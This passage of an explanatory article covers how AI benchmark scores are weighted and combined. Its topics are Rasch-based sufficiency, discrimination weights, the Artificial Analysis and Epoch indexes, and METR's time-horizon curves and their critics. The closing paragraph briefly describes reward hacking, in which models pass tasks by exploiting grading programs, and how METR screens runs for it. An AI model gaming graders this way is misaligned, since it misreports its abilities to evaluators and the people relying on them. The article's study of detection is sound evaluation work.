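In the invented suite, that is 1/60 for an easy task and 1/10 for a hard one, so a hard task counts six times as much. Evaluators can also fix the points in advance, as in many school exams, for example by giving 1 point for an easy task, 2 for a medium one and 4 for a hard one.

Many security contests let the results set the points. Teams try to solve hacking challenges, and a challenge loses value as more teams solve it. In one common formula, the value after $k$ teams have solved it is

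$$v(k) = \max\left(m,\ M-(M-m)\left(\frac{k}{d}\right)^2\right),$$

where $M$ is the starting value, $m$ is the minimum, and $d$ is the number of solves at which the value reaches the minimum. With $M=500$, $m=100$ and $d=40$, a challenge is worth 475 points if ten teams solve it, 400 if 20 do, and 100 if 40 or more do. Nobody has to judge the difficulty beforehand. But a team's total can fall after it has finished, because other teams have solved the same challenges. Like InfraBench's check weights, the points also depend on who took part, and where teams choose their challenges, a challenge may have few solves because few teams tried it.

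Tasks can also be weighted by price. SWE-Lancer, a 2025 OpenAI benchmark, has more than 1,400 freelance software jobs for which clients had paid a total of $1 million. A model's score is the amount it would have earned. The jobs paid between $50 and $32,000, so the largest counts as much as 640 of the smallest. A high price shows that a client wanted the work done, but the work may have been long and not especially difficult.

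The table shows the two models' results under four of these schemes. For the last row, suppose that easy jobs pay $100, medium ones $500 and hard ones $5,000.

| Scheme | Share of the total from hard tasks | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight per task | 10% | 72.0% | 70.0% |
| 1, 2 and 4 points | 25% | 54.4% | 60.6% |
| Equal weight per tier | 33% | 48.3% | 58.3% |
| Money | 70% | 18.6% | 45.9% |

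The models tie on medium tasks, so their ranking depends only on how much a hard task counts relative to an easy one. Model A solves six more easy tasks than Model B, and B solves four more hard tasks than A, so B leads whenever a hard task is worth more than 1.5 easy tasks.

### The cost of unequal weights

Unequal weights make a score noisier, because a few tasks can dominate it. If the tasks' results are independent and equally variable, a weighted average is as noisy as a plain average over a smaller number of tasks. This *effective number of tasks* is

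$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

With equal weight per tier, the weights in the invented suite add up to 3, and their squares add up to

$$60\times\left(\tfrac{1}{60}\right)^2 + 30\times\left(\tfrac{1}{30}\right)^2 + 10\times\left(\tfrac{1}{10}\right)^2 = 0.15.$$

The effective number of tasks is $9/0.15 = 60$, so the 100 tasks count as only 60. It is about 75 for the scheme with 1, 2 and 4 points and about 20 for the money scheme.

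Real tasks are not equally variable, so this should be checked against the two models' pass rates. Suppose that each model attempts every task once and that all tasks in a tier have the same chance of success. The standard error of B's total is then 4.2 points with equal weight per task and 6.2 with equal weight per tier. The ten hard tasks account for 14% of the variance when tasks are weighted equally and 70% when tiers are. With equal weight per tier, each hard task is worth 3.3 points, so B would have tied with A if it had solved one hard task instead of four.

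The extra noise from weighting tiers equally can still be worth accepting. B leads by 10 points under equal tier weights, with a standard error of about 7, while A leads by 2 points in the plain average, with a standard error of about 5. Neither lead is secure, but B's is larger relative to its error. Writing more hard tasks is a better solution, because a suite with the same number of tasks in every tier can weight the tiers equally without adding noise. Repeating the ten existing hard tasks reduces the effect of luck in individual attempts, but it doesn't show how the model would do on other hard tasks.

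Defects in hard tasks also matter more, since one broken hard task can lower every model's score by up to 3.3 points instead of 1. The formula also overstates the effective number of tasks when tasks are similar, because a model tends to pass or fail similar tasks together. METR reduces the weight of tasks from large families for this reason.

### When the number of solved tasks is enough

If the Rasch model holds and every AI model attempts every task, giving extra points for hard tasks adds no information about ability.

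To see why, let $x_i$ be 1 if a model solves task $i$ and 0 if it fails, and let $r=\sum_i x_i$ be the number of tasks it solves. The Rasch model gives a particular pattern of results the probability

$$\prod_i \frac{e^{x_i(\theta-b_i)}}{1+e^{\theta-b_i}} = \frac{e^{\theta r}\; e^{-\sum_i x_i b_i}}{\prod_i \left(1+e^{\theta-b_i}\right)}.$$

The denominator is the same for every pattern of results, and the factor $e^{-\sum_i x_i b_i}$ does not contain the ability $\theta$, so the results and the ability appear together only in $e^{\theta r}$. Two models that solve the same number of tasks therefore get the same estimate of ability, whichever tasks they solve. Statisticians call $r$ a *sufficient statistic* for $\theta$.

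A suite of two tasks makes this easier to believe. One has difficulty 0 and the other has difficulty 2, and a model solves exactly one of them. The odds that it solved the easier one are

$$\frac{e^{\theta-0}}{e^{\theta-2}} = e^2 \approx 7.4,$$

or a probability of 88%. The ability has cancelled out. A strong model is much less likely than a weak one to fail either task, but if it does fail exactly one, the chance that it failed the harder one is 88% in both cases. A model that solves only the hard task has also failed the easy one, and the two surprises offset each other exactly.

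Task difficulties still affect how the count converts to an ability estimate. The best estimate is the $\theta$ at which the expected number of solved tasks equals the actual number, so solving 70 out of 100 gives a higher estimate on a harder suite. But on the same suite, a model that solves 71 tasks always gets a higher estimate than one that solves 70, so the estimates rank models in the same order as the plain average.

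Extra points then only add noise. Write $I_i=p_i(1-p_i)$ for the information from task $i$. A weighted score measures ability with a precision of

$$\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i I_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2 I_i},$$

which is highest when all the weights are equal. Suppose that the easy, medium and hard tasks in the invented suite have Rasch difficulties −2, 0 and 2, and that a new model has ability 0. With equal weights, the precision is 14.8. It falls to 12.2 with 1, 2 and 4 points, as if someone had thrown away about 18 of the 100 tasks. With equal tiers it falls to 10.3, as if 31 tasks were gone.

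Difficulty matters when models attempt different tasks. Solving five out of ten hard tasks shows more ability than solving five out of ten easy ones, but the number solved is the same in both cases.

### Weights that follow discrimination

The result changes if tasks differ in discrimination. With a discrimination $a_i$ for each task, the ability and the results appear together in

$$e^{\theta\sum_i a_i x_i}.$$

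The sufficient statistic is now $\sum_i a_i x_i$, so the best weight for each task is its discrimination $a_i$. The task's difficulty $b_i$ still doesn't affect its weight. If an easy task has a discrimination of 2 and a hard one has 0.5, solving the easy task should count four times as much.

Such a hard task is plausible. When nearly every model guesses on a multiple-choice question, luck largely decides which models get it right. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, also found that many questions with low discrimination had wrong answers in the answer key. Extra points for difficulty would give these questions more weight, whereas weighting by discrimination gives them less.

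Hofmann and colleagues write that correctly answering an easy question affects an ability estimate differently from correctly answering a hard one. On a fixed set of questions, this is true only to the extent that the questions differ in discrimination. It does apply to their own method, which picks different questions for each model. With discrimination, the formula for a question's information becomes

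$$I = a^2\,p(1-p),$$

and the method keeps choosing the question with the most information at the model's current estimated ability.

They tested it on six models at many points during training, using it to predict each model's rank on a second benchmark of the same ability. An existing method that used 1,848 questions per benchmark was off by 14.5 places on average, and theirs was off by 8.3. They attribute the better predictions to the ability estimates, while the choice of questions mainly made the scores steadier. This is good evidence that a fitted score can predict a model's rank on another test better than plain accuracy can, although the six models are much weaker than current ones.

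In *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*, Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026) looked at how much these weights change rankings. They estimated the discrimination of every question in seven benchmarks, using 140 models for one and 2,211 for the other six. For each benchmark, they measured how unequal the discriminations were by dividing their standard deviation by their mean. They then compared the ranking by estimated ability with the ranking by average accuracy.

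The rankings by ability and by accuracy agreed less when the discriminations were more unequal, both across all the models and within the top 20%. For example, on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, Qwen2-Math-72B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-72B ranked substantially higher by ability than by accuracy.

Some of this relationship follows from the mathematics, because the estimated abilities can rank models differently from accuracy only when the discriminations are unequal. Qu and colleagues therefore show that discriminations in real benchmarks vary enough to change the rankings, but not that the new rankings are more accurate. Showing that would require an outside check, such as the second benchmark that Hofmann and colleagues used. The estimates also need a lot of data, which Li and colleagues' 35 real models may not have provided.

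### Extra points as a judgement of value

A hard task can still be worth more than an easy one. The sufficiency result concerns the best way to estimate a single underlying ability, but many people who use scores want to know something else. If a laboratory values one solved hard problem as much as ten solved easy ones, it should give the hard problem ten times the weight, even though the score will be noisier. Extra points for hard tasks reflect how much someone values solving them, and evaluators should justify the points on that basis.

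The result also depends on the Rasch model, which doesn't fit A and B. Adding a discrimination parameter for each task doesn't fix this, because the more able of the two would still have the better chance on every task. For A and B, choosing weights means deciding which of their differences should count.

Real models can differ in this way even when their totals nearly match. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, describe two 70-billion-parameter models whose totals on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning questions, differ by seven correct answers out of 5,761. One is better at putting adjectives in the right order, and the other is better at a type of logic puzzle. To capture such differences, Luo and colleagues place models and questions on a map and extend the Rasch formula to

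$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \theta_m - b_i - \lVert z_m - w_i\rVert,$$

where the last term is the distance between model $m$ and question $i$. A model does better than its general ability would suggest on questions near it, and worse on distant ones.

The map also showed a difference between models that has little to do with reasoning. Questions often lay close together because they had the same correct answer, such as "Yes" or "No", and some models did better when a particular answer was correct. Luo and colleagues estimated how much this contributed to each model's score. When they removed that contribution, two models only 14 correct answers apart moved hundreds of places in rank, in opposite directions. Someone has to decide whether a tendency to do well on "Yes" questions should count toward a reasoning score, and that tendency isn't visible in the total alone.

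### Artificial Analysis's chosen weights

A *composite index* combines whole benchmarks into one number, so its makers must choose or estimate a weight for each benchmark. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, chooses the weights for its Intelligence Index, which averages nine evaluations across knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. In version 5.0.1, from November 2026, the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives each of these four categories 25%. The science share consists of 15% for a set of scientific tasks in a computer terminal and 10% for a set of physics problems.

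Weights for whole benchmarks also imply weights for individual tasks. The physics set has a weight of 10% and contains 40 problems, so each problem is worth 0.25 index points. HLE-Diamond has the same weight but contains 1,000 difficult academic questions, so each question is worth 0.01 points. One physics problem counts as much as 25 of these questions. If all nine evaluations were plain averages over their tasks, the effective number of tasks in the index would be about 840, compared with an actual total of 5,156.

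One of the nine is not an average over tasks. AA-Briefcase, which consists of long office projects, uses an Elo rating, a scale from chess that Artificial Analysis derives from comparisons between models' work and from a checklist. To combine it with percentages, Artificial Analysis converts it by

$$s = \frac{\text{Elo}-500}{2000},$$

with limits at 0 and 1. At a weight of 15%, a lead of 100 Elo points adds 0.75 points to the index. If the divisor were 1,000, it would add 1.5, so the conversion affects the rating's influence as much as the official weight does.

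The rule for credit within a task can also change a model's overall score. AutomationBench-AA, a set of business workflows, gives partial credit unless the model breaks a rule, which reduces the task's score to zero. According to Artificial Analysis, GPT-6 Astra scored 68.5% on this measure but fully completed only 41.6% of the workflows. The benchmark has a 5% weight in the index, so counting only completed workflows would have lowered Astra's index score by 1.3 points. Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 were tied at 53 at the time, so a change this small could affect which model leads.

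Artificial Analysis revised the weights repeatedly in 2026. The first column covers the category that it called "Agents" before version 5.0.

| Version | Knowledge work | Coding | Science | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 (January) | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 4.1 (June) | 34% | 24% | 24% | 18% |
| 4.3 (September) | 30% | 20% | 20% | 30% |
| 5.0.1 (November) | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

The categories are weighted equally again, but many of their tests have changed. Version 4.1 dropped one test because it was saturated (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Later versions added harder tasks and more tests with private questions, which developers can't train on as easily.

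These changes make scores from different versions incomparable. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Claude Opus 5 a score of 63 in August, under version 4.1.1, and 51 in September, under version 4.3. Astra scored 53 in September on the same tests, two points higher than Opus 5, but a reader who compared that score with Opus 5's August score would conclude that Astra was much weaker.

The new tests probably caused most of the drop. Raschka (2026), who keeps a public gallery of model designs, lists category scores for Mistral Large 4 under version 5.0: 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general knowledge. With equal weights, these give the official total of 26.0, apart from a small rounding difference. With the category weights from June, they would give 27.2. A large change in weights therefore moves this model's index by about one point, while Opus 5 lost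 12. Raschka records the version and date with every score, and both are needed to compare scores over time.

Evaluators who choose weights need a reason for them, and one good reason is how often people do each kind of work. Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* has a separate set of indexes for particular professions, and it bases each capability's weight on how often that capability appears in the profession's real tasks. In the index for finance and accounting, carrying out office projects counts for 30% and business knowledge for 25%. Frequent tasks aren't necessarily important, but users can at least check these weights against their own work.

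### Epoch's fitted index

Epoch AI estimates its weights from the results. Its Capabilities Index uses the approach of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which places models and benchmarks on a single scale. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index combines 41 benchmarks. The formula in Epoch AI's *Methodology* is the Rasch model with discrimination, applied to a whole benchmark instead of a single task:

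$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}.$$

Here $C_m$ is the model's capability (its value on the index), $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope $\alpha_b$ corresponds to discrimination. Epoch sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a capability of 130 and GPT-5 has 150.

Two benchmarks of the same difficulty, 145.4, show the effect of the slope. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles with a slope of 0.21, a model needs to gain about 13 index points to raise its expected score from 20% to 80%. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks with a slope of 0.08, it needs to gain about 35 points. ARC-AGI therefore separates models near its own difficulty much better, but WeirdML remains useful over a wider range.

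Epoch also estimates how noisy each benchmark is, with $\sigma_b$ as the standard deviation of scores around an expected 50%. If every model took the same benchmarks, and no score was close to 0% or 100%, the formulas imply that the index would rank models by roughly

$$\sum_b \frac{\alpha_b}{\sigma_b^2}\,s_b,$$

where $s_b$ is the score on benchmark $b$. With equal noise, a percentage point on ARC-AGI would count about 2.6 times as much as one on WeirdML. As with single tasks, the weight follows discrimination and not difficulty.

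Epoch AI says in its FAQ that performance on harder benchmarks is more informative about general capability. That is true for the strongest models, because they all score near 100% on the easier benchmarks. For weak models, easier benchmarks are more informative. The fit also has to account for each benchmark's difficulty, because models are evaluated on different benchmarks.

Because the fit can handle missing results, Epoch AI can compare models that were never run on the same tests, as long as results from other models link those tests. Epoch can also add new benchmarks without abandoning the old ones, so it can report that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. Artificial Analysis would have to run old models on its new tests to report a similar trend. Epoch includes a model only if it has at least four scores between 10% and 90%, since scores near 0% or 100%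 give little information about capability.

Epoch also publishes 90% intervals for these values. OpenAI's o1 has a value of 142.7 (140.9 to 143.7), and the March 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro has 144.6 (142.6 to 147.3). The intervals overlap, so the order of these two models is less certain than the single values suggest. The intervals describe each model's position relative to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, which have no uncertainty because Epoch uses them to define the scale.

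A fitted index has drawbacks too. A value of 145 means nothing until someone converts it into expected scores on particular benchmarks, whereas a user can trace an Artificial Analysis score back to nine test results. Epoch's values can also change when it adds data about other models. The index still depends on human choices, because Epoch decides which benchmarks to include. If it added ten more mathematics benchmarks, the common scale would reflect mathematics more heavily, even though nobody had set a weight.

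More seriously, the weights reflect how closely a benchmark tracks the others, which may have little to do with how important it is. Suppose a benchmark measures a dangerous laboratory skill that appears in a few models regardless of their general ability. The fit would give the benchmark a shallow slope or a high noise level, and either would reduce its weight, so a model could acquire the skill with little change in its index value.

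Some evidence also suggests against using one scale for many kinds of tests. Hofmann and colleagues got worse results when they fitted a single ability across all six of their benchmarks than when they fitted a separate ability for each. Epoch partly addresses this by publishing separate indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cyber skills. For example, a model can have a value of 160 in mathematics but 155 overall, which means its mathematics scores are typical of a more capable model.

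## Fitting a success curve: time horizons

Evaluators can fit a curve that shows how a model's chance of success falls as tasks get harder, instead of averaging its results. They then report the difficulty at which the curve crosses a chosen success rate, usually 50% or 80%. METR measures difficulty by how long a task takes skilled people, so its result is a length of time, called the *time horizon*. METR introduced this measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which gives OpenAI's o3 a 50% time horizon of around 110 minutes. The paper also reports that the 50% time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

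In principle, a horizon doesn't depend on the mix of task difficulties. If METR added a hundred one-minute tasks that o3 always passes, o3's average score would rise, but the length of task it completes half the time would stay the same.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long a model can work alone. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Many short tasks also don't count as one long task. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems are still one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could each take one.

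### METR's model

METR's roughly 230 tasks belong to about 80 families, each containing between one and 20 similar tasks. A model usually attempts each task eight times, and each attempt either passes or fails. METR assumes that the chance of success on a task that takes people time $t$ is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}, \qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad \ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta\,(\ln h - \ln t).$$

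When $t=h$, the chance of success is 50%, so $h$ is the 50% horizon. The slope $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If $\beta=1$, doubling a task's length halves the odds of success. The formula resembles the Rasch model with discrimination, but here the slope belongs to the AI model, not the task. The curves of two AI models can therefore cross, which cannot happen under the Rasch model.

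METR fits $h$ and $\beta$ separately for each AI model. If $S_i$ is the share of attempts at task $i$ that succeed, the best-fitting values are those that maximise

$$\sum_i w_i\left[S_i\ln p_i + (1-S_i)\ln(1-p_i)\right].$$

The weight $w_i$ is one over the square root of the number of tasks in the family. In a family of 16 tasks, each has a weight of 1/4, so the whole family counts as much as four unrelated tasks, a compromise between counting it as 16 tasks and counting it as one. METR found that dropping these weights changes horizons by less than 10%.

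To get the 80% horizon, METR sets $p=0.8$ in the fitted curve and solves for the length:

$$t_{80} = h\left(\tfrac14\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

Suppose that in the invented suite the easy tasks take people 4 minutes, the medium ones an hour and the hard ones 15 hours, and that every task is its own family. Fitting the curve to the results of models A and B gives:

| | Slope $\beta$ | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
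|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1.17 | 55 minutes | 17 minutes |
| Model B | 0.47 | 2 hours | 6 minutes |

At a 50% success rate, B's time horizon is about twice A's, but at 80% it is about a third of A's. Which model ranks higher therefore depends on the success rate chosen, much as a ranking by average score depends on the weights. The curve also fits B poorly, since it predicts a pass rate of 28% on the hard tasks and B solved 40% of them.

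METR estimates the uncertainty with a *bootstrap*. It draws task families at random, allowing repeats, then draws tasks within those families and attempts within those tasks. It refits the curve to each resampled suite and reports the range that contains 95% of the results. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR reported a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The intervals for comparisons between models are somewhat narrower, because different models tend to succeed on the same tasks, but METR still sees little point in caring whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

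A model's success rate can also vary a lot between tasks of similar length, even when it averages 50%. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### When a better record gives a lower horizon

In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had METR's highest 50% horizon, at 11 hours 59 minutes. As an experiment, METR recalculated the model's horizons as if it had passed every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes. This improved its results on some tasks and worsened none, but its 50% horizon fell to 9 hours. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours.

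A small invented example shows how this can happen. A suite has only 15-minute tasks and four-hour tasks, and a model passes 75% of the longer ones. The curve can match both pass rates exactly, so its horizons follow directly from them:

| Pass rate at 15 minutes | Pass rate at 4 hours | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 75% | 64 hours | 1 h 56 min |
| 98.8% | 75% | 10 hours | 3 h 8 min |

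With a 90% pass rate on the 15-minute tasks, the model's success rate drops only to 75% on the four-hour tasks, which are 16 times longer. In METR's formula, the odds of success fall by the same factor for each 16-fold increase in task length, so the curve reaches 50% at 64 hours. If the model makes fewer mistakes on the 15-minute tasks and its four-hour pass rate stays the same, the curve is steeper and reaches 50% at a much shorter task length. The suite has no tasks near 64 hours that could show which extrapolation is right.

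Opus 4.6 showed a similar pattern, with horizons that imply a slope of about 0.6 with the real results and over 0.9 with the altered ones. METR's suite has few long tasks and none over 30 hours, so the data only weakly constrain the curve at that end. For weaker models, whose horizons lie well within the range of the tasks, METR found no substantial fall.

A few failures on easy tasks strongly influence the fit because the formula gives them a very low probability. Suppose a model fails one of ten attempts at easy tasks. This result is about 39 times as probable under a curve that predicts 90% success on those tasks as under one that predicts 99.9%. The fit therefore favours a shallow curve, even if the failure was a slip unrelated to the model's ability on long tasks.

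METR had earlier made a mistake that flattened the curves further. Until March 2026, its software subtracted a penalty proportional to $\beta^2$ from the quantity it was maximising. This technique, called *regularisation*, can stop a curve from fitting noise, but METR had no good reason to pull slopes towards zero. Flattening a curve moves its 50% crossing point further from where most of the tasks lie, so the penalty raised the 50% horizons of strong models and lowered those of weak ones. It also generally lowered 80% horizons. Correcting the mistake cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

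### Other curves

METR tried about ten other ways of fitting the results. Some allow for occasional failures on easy tasks. One multiplies the predicted chance of success by 0.995, so that even the easiest task has a failure rate of one in 200. Another uses a Cauchy curve, which approaches 100% much more slowly than the logistic curve. Ten units from its midpoint, it predicts failure on about 3% of attempts, compared with less than one in 20,000 for the logistic curve. METR also tried a Weibull curve, which treats a failure like a death in a survival study, and several methods that smooth the observed pass rates without assuming a formula.

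For Opus 4.6, reasonable methods gave 50% horizons that differed by a factor of about 1.5 and 80% horizons that differed by a factor of 2. Most of these methods lowered the 50% horizon.

To compare the methods, METR removed one family of tasks at a time, fitted each curve to the rest, and predicted the AI models' results on the missing family. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model gave the best predictions. METR suggests that estimating a separate slope for each model adds noise that outweighs the benefit.

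A common slope also removes the odd result for Opus 4.6. Whatever the slope, the best-fitting $h$ satisfies

$$\sum_i w_i\,p_i(h) = \sum_i w_i\,S_i,$$

so the expected weighted score equals the actual one. If the slope is fixed, any extra success raises the right-hand side, and $h$ has to rise to match it. The horizon then depends only on the model's weighted average. One critic of METR's chart did in fact recover its trend from overall accuracy and the distribution of task lengths, using a slope of 0.7 for every model.

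The critic took this as a sign that the horizon adds little to a plain average, which is nearly right for ranking models. But the reason for fitting the curve is to convert scores into human time. A reader who has never seen the suite can understand a horizon of four hours, but not a score of 62%. The conversion also lets us compare horizons from suites with different mixes of tasks, provided that human time predicts success about equally well in each. Sometimes human time doesn't predict success at all. On SWE-Lancer, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price, which should roughly follow the hours of work, and a model's success rate. METR says it doesn't know why.

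### Which tasks, and how long they really are

METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve. About 15% of its tasks are public, and leaving them out changes the 50% horizon by 5% to 10% for most models. For Opus 4.6, leaving them out reduced the horizon by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of this drop came from RE-Bench, a group of five AI research tasks on which Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor.

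Developers can train on public tasks, so the result looks suspicious. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of them, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised the RE-Bench tasks. METR takes the scores as real because they fit the model's strength at optimisation problems. Even if the scores are real, a handful of tasks that suit this model added almost five hours to its horizon.

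Errors in the recorded task lengths, by contrast, can flatten the curve and lower the 80% horizon. For example, if METR records a ten-hour task as taking one hour, a model that fails it seems to have failed a fairly easy task. Some of the longest recorded lengths are probably overestimates. When METR capped all lengths at eight hours to test how much this matters, recent models' 50% horizons fell by 10% to 15%.

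METR also used SIMEX to estimate what the horizons would be without noise in the task lengths. It added more random error to the lengths, measured how much the horizon rose, and extrapolated back to zero noise. If doubling the noise raises the horizon by 56% on average, removing the original noise should divide it by 1.56, a fall of 36%. The table gives the results for Opus 4.6's 50% horizon. Except in the first row, the uncorrected values are calculated from METR's percentages.

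| Curve | Uncorrected | Corrected for noise | Corrected, private tasks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's logistic curve | 12.0 h | 7.6 h | 5.3 h |
| Logistic with a 99.5% ceiling | 11.2 h | 7.1 h | 5.2 h |
| Logistic with a common slope | 8.4 h | 7.9 h | 5.6 h |
| Weibull | 11.2 h | 6.8 h | 5.2 h |

After the correction, the four curves nearly agree, so much of the apparent disagreement about shape may come from noise in the lengths. But the correction is very uncertain. When METR added about as much noise as the data already contained, the horizon sometimes didn't change and sometimes rose by 150%.

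Another reasonable correction is to account for failed human attempts, which METR leaves out because people often failed for irrelevant reasons. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that this raises the horizons by 28% to 47%, which could cancel most of the reduction from SIMEX.

The growth rate is much less sensitive to such choices. If every task really takes twice as long as METR recorded, every horizon doubles, but the doubling time stays the same. In all of ErnestScribbler's variations, the doubling time changed by less than 10%. Even an error that grows with task length has little effect over a wide enough range. Task lengths in METR's original suite span a factor of about 10,000, or 13.3 doublings. If the recorded lengths of the longest tasks are exaggerated twice as much as those of the shortest, the true range is 12.3 doublings, and a measured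 doubling time of seven months should be about seven and a half.

The same error matters more over a shorter period. Most of METR's longer tasks have only an estimated length, and Tom Cunningham, a researcher at METR, has pointed out that a systematic error in those estimates could distort how much progress sped up in 2025. ErnestScribbler raises the related problem that if METR gave its harder tasks to more capable people, the recorded lengths of those tasks are too short and the doubling time could be wrong. The public data don't show whether METR did this.

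### The critics' case

One common objection is that the horizon depends on too few tasks. In 2025, the best models had horizons between one and four hours, and METR's original data had only 14 tasks of that length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed roughly 60% of the tasks that take one to two hours but none of those that take two to four, and its horizon was 59 minutes. The two-to-four-hour group had only six tasks, mostly security puzzles, so a developer that happened to train its model on security problems could have raised the horizon considerably.

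METR largely accepts this about individual models. It says the original suite of about 170 tasks was big enough at first but lacked longer tasks to test later models. It defends the long-run trend, which covers horizons from seconds to hours and doesn't depend on one group of 14 tasks. The trend also doesn't depend on the logistic formula, since many other falling curves give much the same result. When METR (2026) enlarged the suite and re-estimated 14 models, the new horizons generally lay within the old intervals, but those intervals were wide, so this was a weak test.

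Another dispute is about what an 80% horizon means, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. It could be the length at which a model has an 80% chance on a task of typical difficulty, or the length at which it has an 80% chance on a randomly chosen task. Suppose a model has an 80% chance on a typical one-hour task. If a third of one-hour tasks are typical, a third much easier and a third much harder, its chances might be 80%, 98% and 25%, which average 68%. The hard tasks lower the average far more than the easy ones raise it, so 80% on typical tasks is a weaker achievement than 80% on randomly chosen ones. At 50%, the two effects balance and the definitions agree.

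A critic refitted METR's data with a separate difficulty for each task. For one model, this gave an 80% horizon of around 110 minutes for typical tasks and 5 minutes for random ones, compared with METR's 42. The critic had at first believed that METR was measuring success on typical tasks, but conceded that this was wrong. METR's researchers had replied that its curve pools hard and easy tasks of a given length, so its shallow slope already reflects the variation in difficulty and the result is closer to the figure for random tasks. The 5-minute figure may be too low, because the refit treats noise in the estimated task lengths as real variation in difficulty. A statistician who works with METR separated the two and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's.

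METR warns against relying heavily on the 80% figure. Both horizons come from one curve with two parameters, so better results on very hard tasks can flatten the curve and lower the 80% horizon. A 99% horizon cannot yet be measured. METR estimates that measuring it would require about 300 very different tasks in each band of length, with almost no faulty ones. If 2% of the tasks were impossible, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

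Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questions whether each doubling of task length is an equal step in difficulty. In METR's formula, going from 3 minutes to 30 is as large a step as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, because both multiply the length by ten. Fithian used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how hard tasks of each length are for AI, and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes but rises roughly as METR assumes outside that range. Time horizons could therefore double almost four times with little gain in ability, and METR's chart would show a burst of progress. Fithian's curve predicted held-out results better than METR's did, but it is based on the same tasks, so the flat stretch could partly reflect which tasks of that length METR happened to include.

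The most important practical objection is that METR's tasks are tidier than real work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares the horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google released in 2026 about their own use of AI. Naam estimates that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure upwards to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. He puts the corresponding METR-style estimates at 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

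Those multiples overstate the measured gap, because the METR-style estimates are projections from another index and METR hadn't tested the models. The highest 80% horizon on the chart Naam shows is about four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. That is still 15 times OpenAI's figure and 27 times Google's. Part of the gap arises because METR times skilled contractors who are new to each task, and someone who knows the project can be much faster, by some estimates up to ten times. METR says its two-hour tasks are best understood as what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. The remaining gap suggests that success on self-contained, automatically graded tasks carries over only partly to ordinary research work.

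Horizons also vary with the kind of work. METR found similar horizons for mathematics and software, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a model operates a computer by looking at the screen.

### A cyber horizon with a token limit

The UK's AISI applies the method to cyber tasks, such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a website, and reports the 80% horizon. It limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text a model reads and writes. With that limit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes.

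Without the limit, the latest models pass so many tasks that AISI can't calculate a horizon. A model that passed every task would have an infinite horizon, just as a task that no model passes has an infinite Rasch difficulty. Even with the limit, Claude Mythos Preview passed all six tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. GPT-5.5 passed five of them on every attempt, and it solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the limit. The suite's longest task takes 12 hours, so the upper ends of these two models' intervals are very high.

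AISI acknowledges that the token limit understates what models can do. It allows up to 100 million tokens in its simulated networks, 40 times as many. Newer models benefit more from a large budget than older ones, so a fixed limit probably also hides some of the progress between them. The reported horizon describes what a model can do with a small token budget, so a government worried about a well-funded attacker also needs results without the limit.

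In November 2025, AISI estimated that the cyber horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, which means the horizon was growing about sixfold a year instead of threefold. Leaving out any single model kept the newer estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 later had horizons well above the trend. AISI says it can't tell whether they mark a faster trend or a one-off jump, and its suite has only six tasks at the long end, which gives it little statistical power to distinguish the two.

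### Cheating and longer tasks

A time horizon close to the length of a suite's longest tasks also depends on how evaluators score cheating. A model may pass a task by exploiting the grading program instead of doing the work, and researchers call this *reward hacking*. METR searches its runs for it with keywords and language models, and human reviewers check the flagged runs and decide whether to rescore them.

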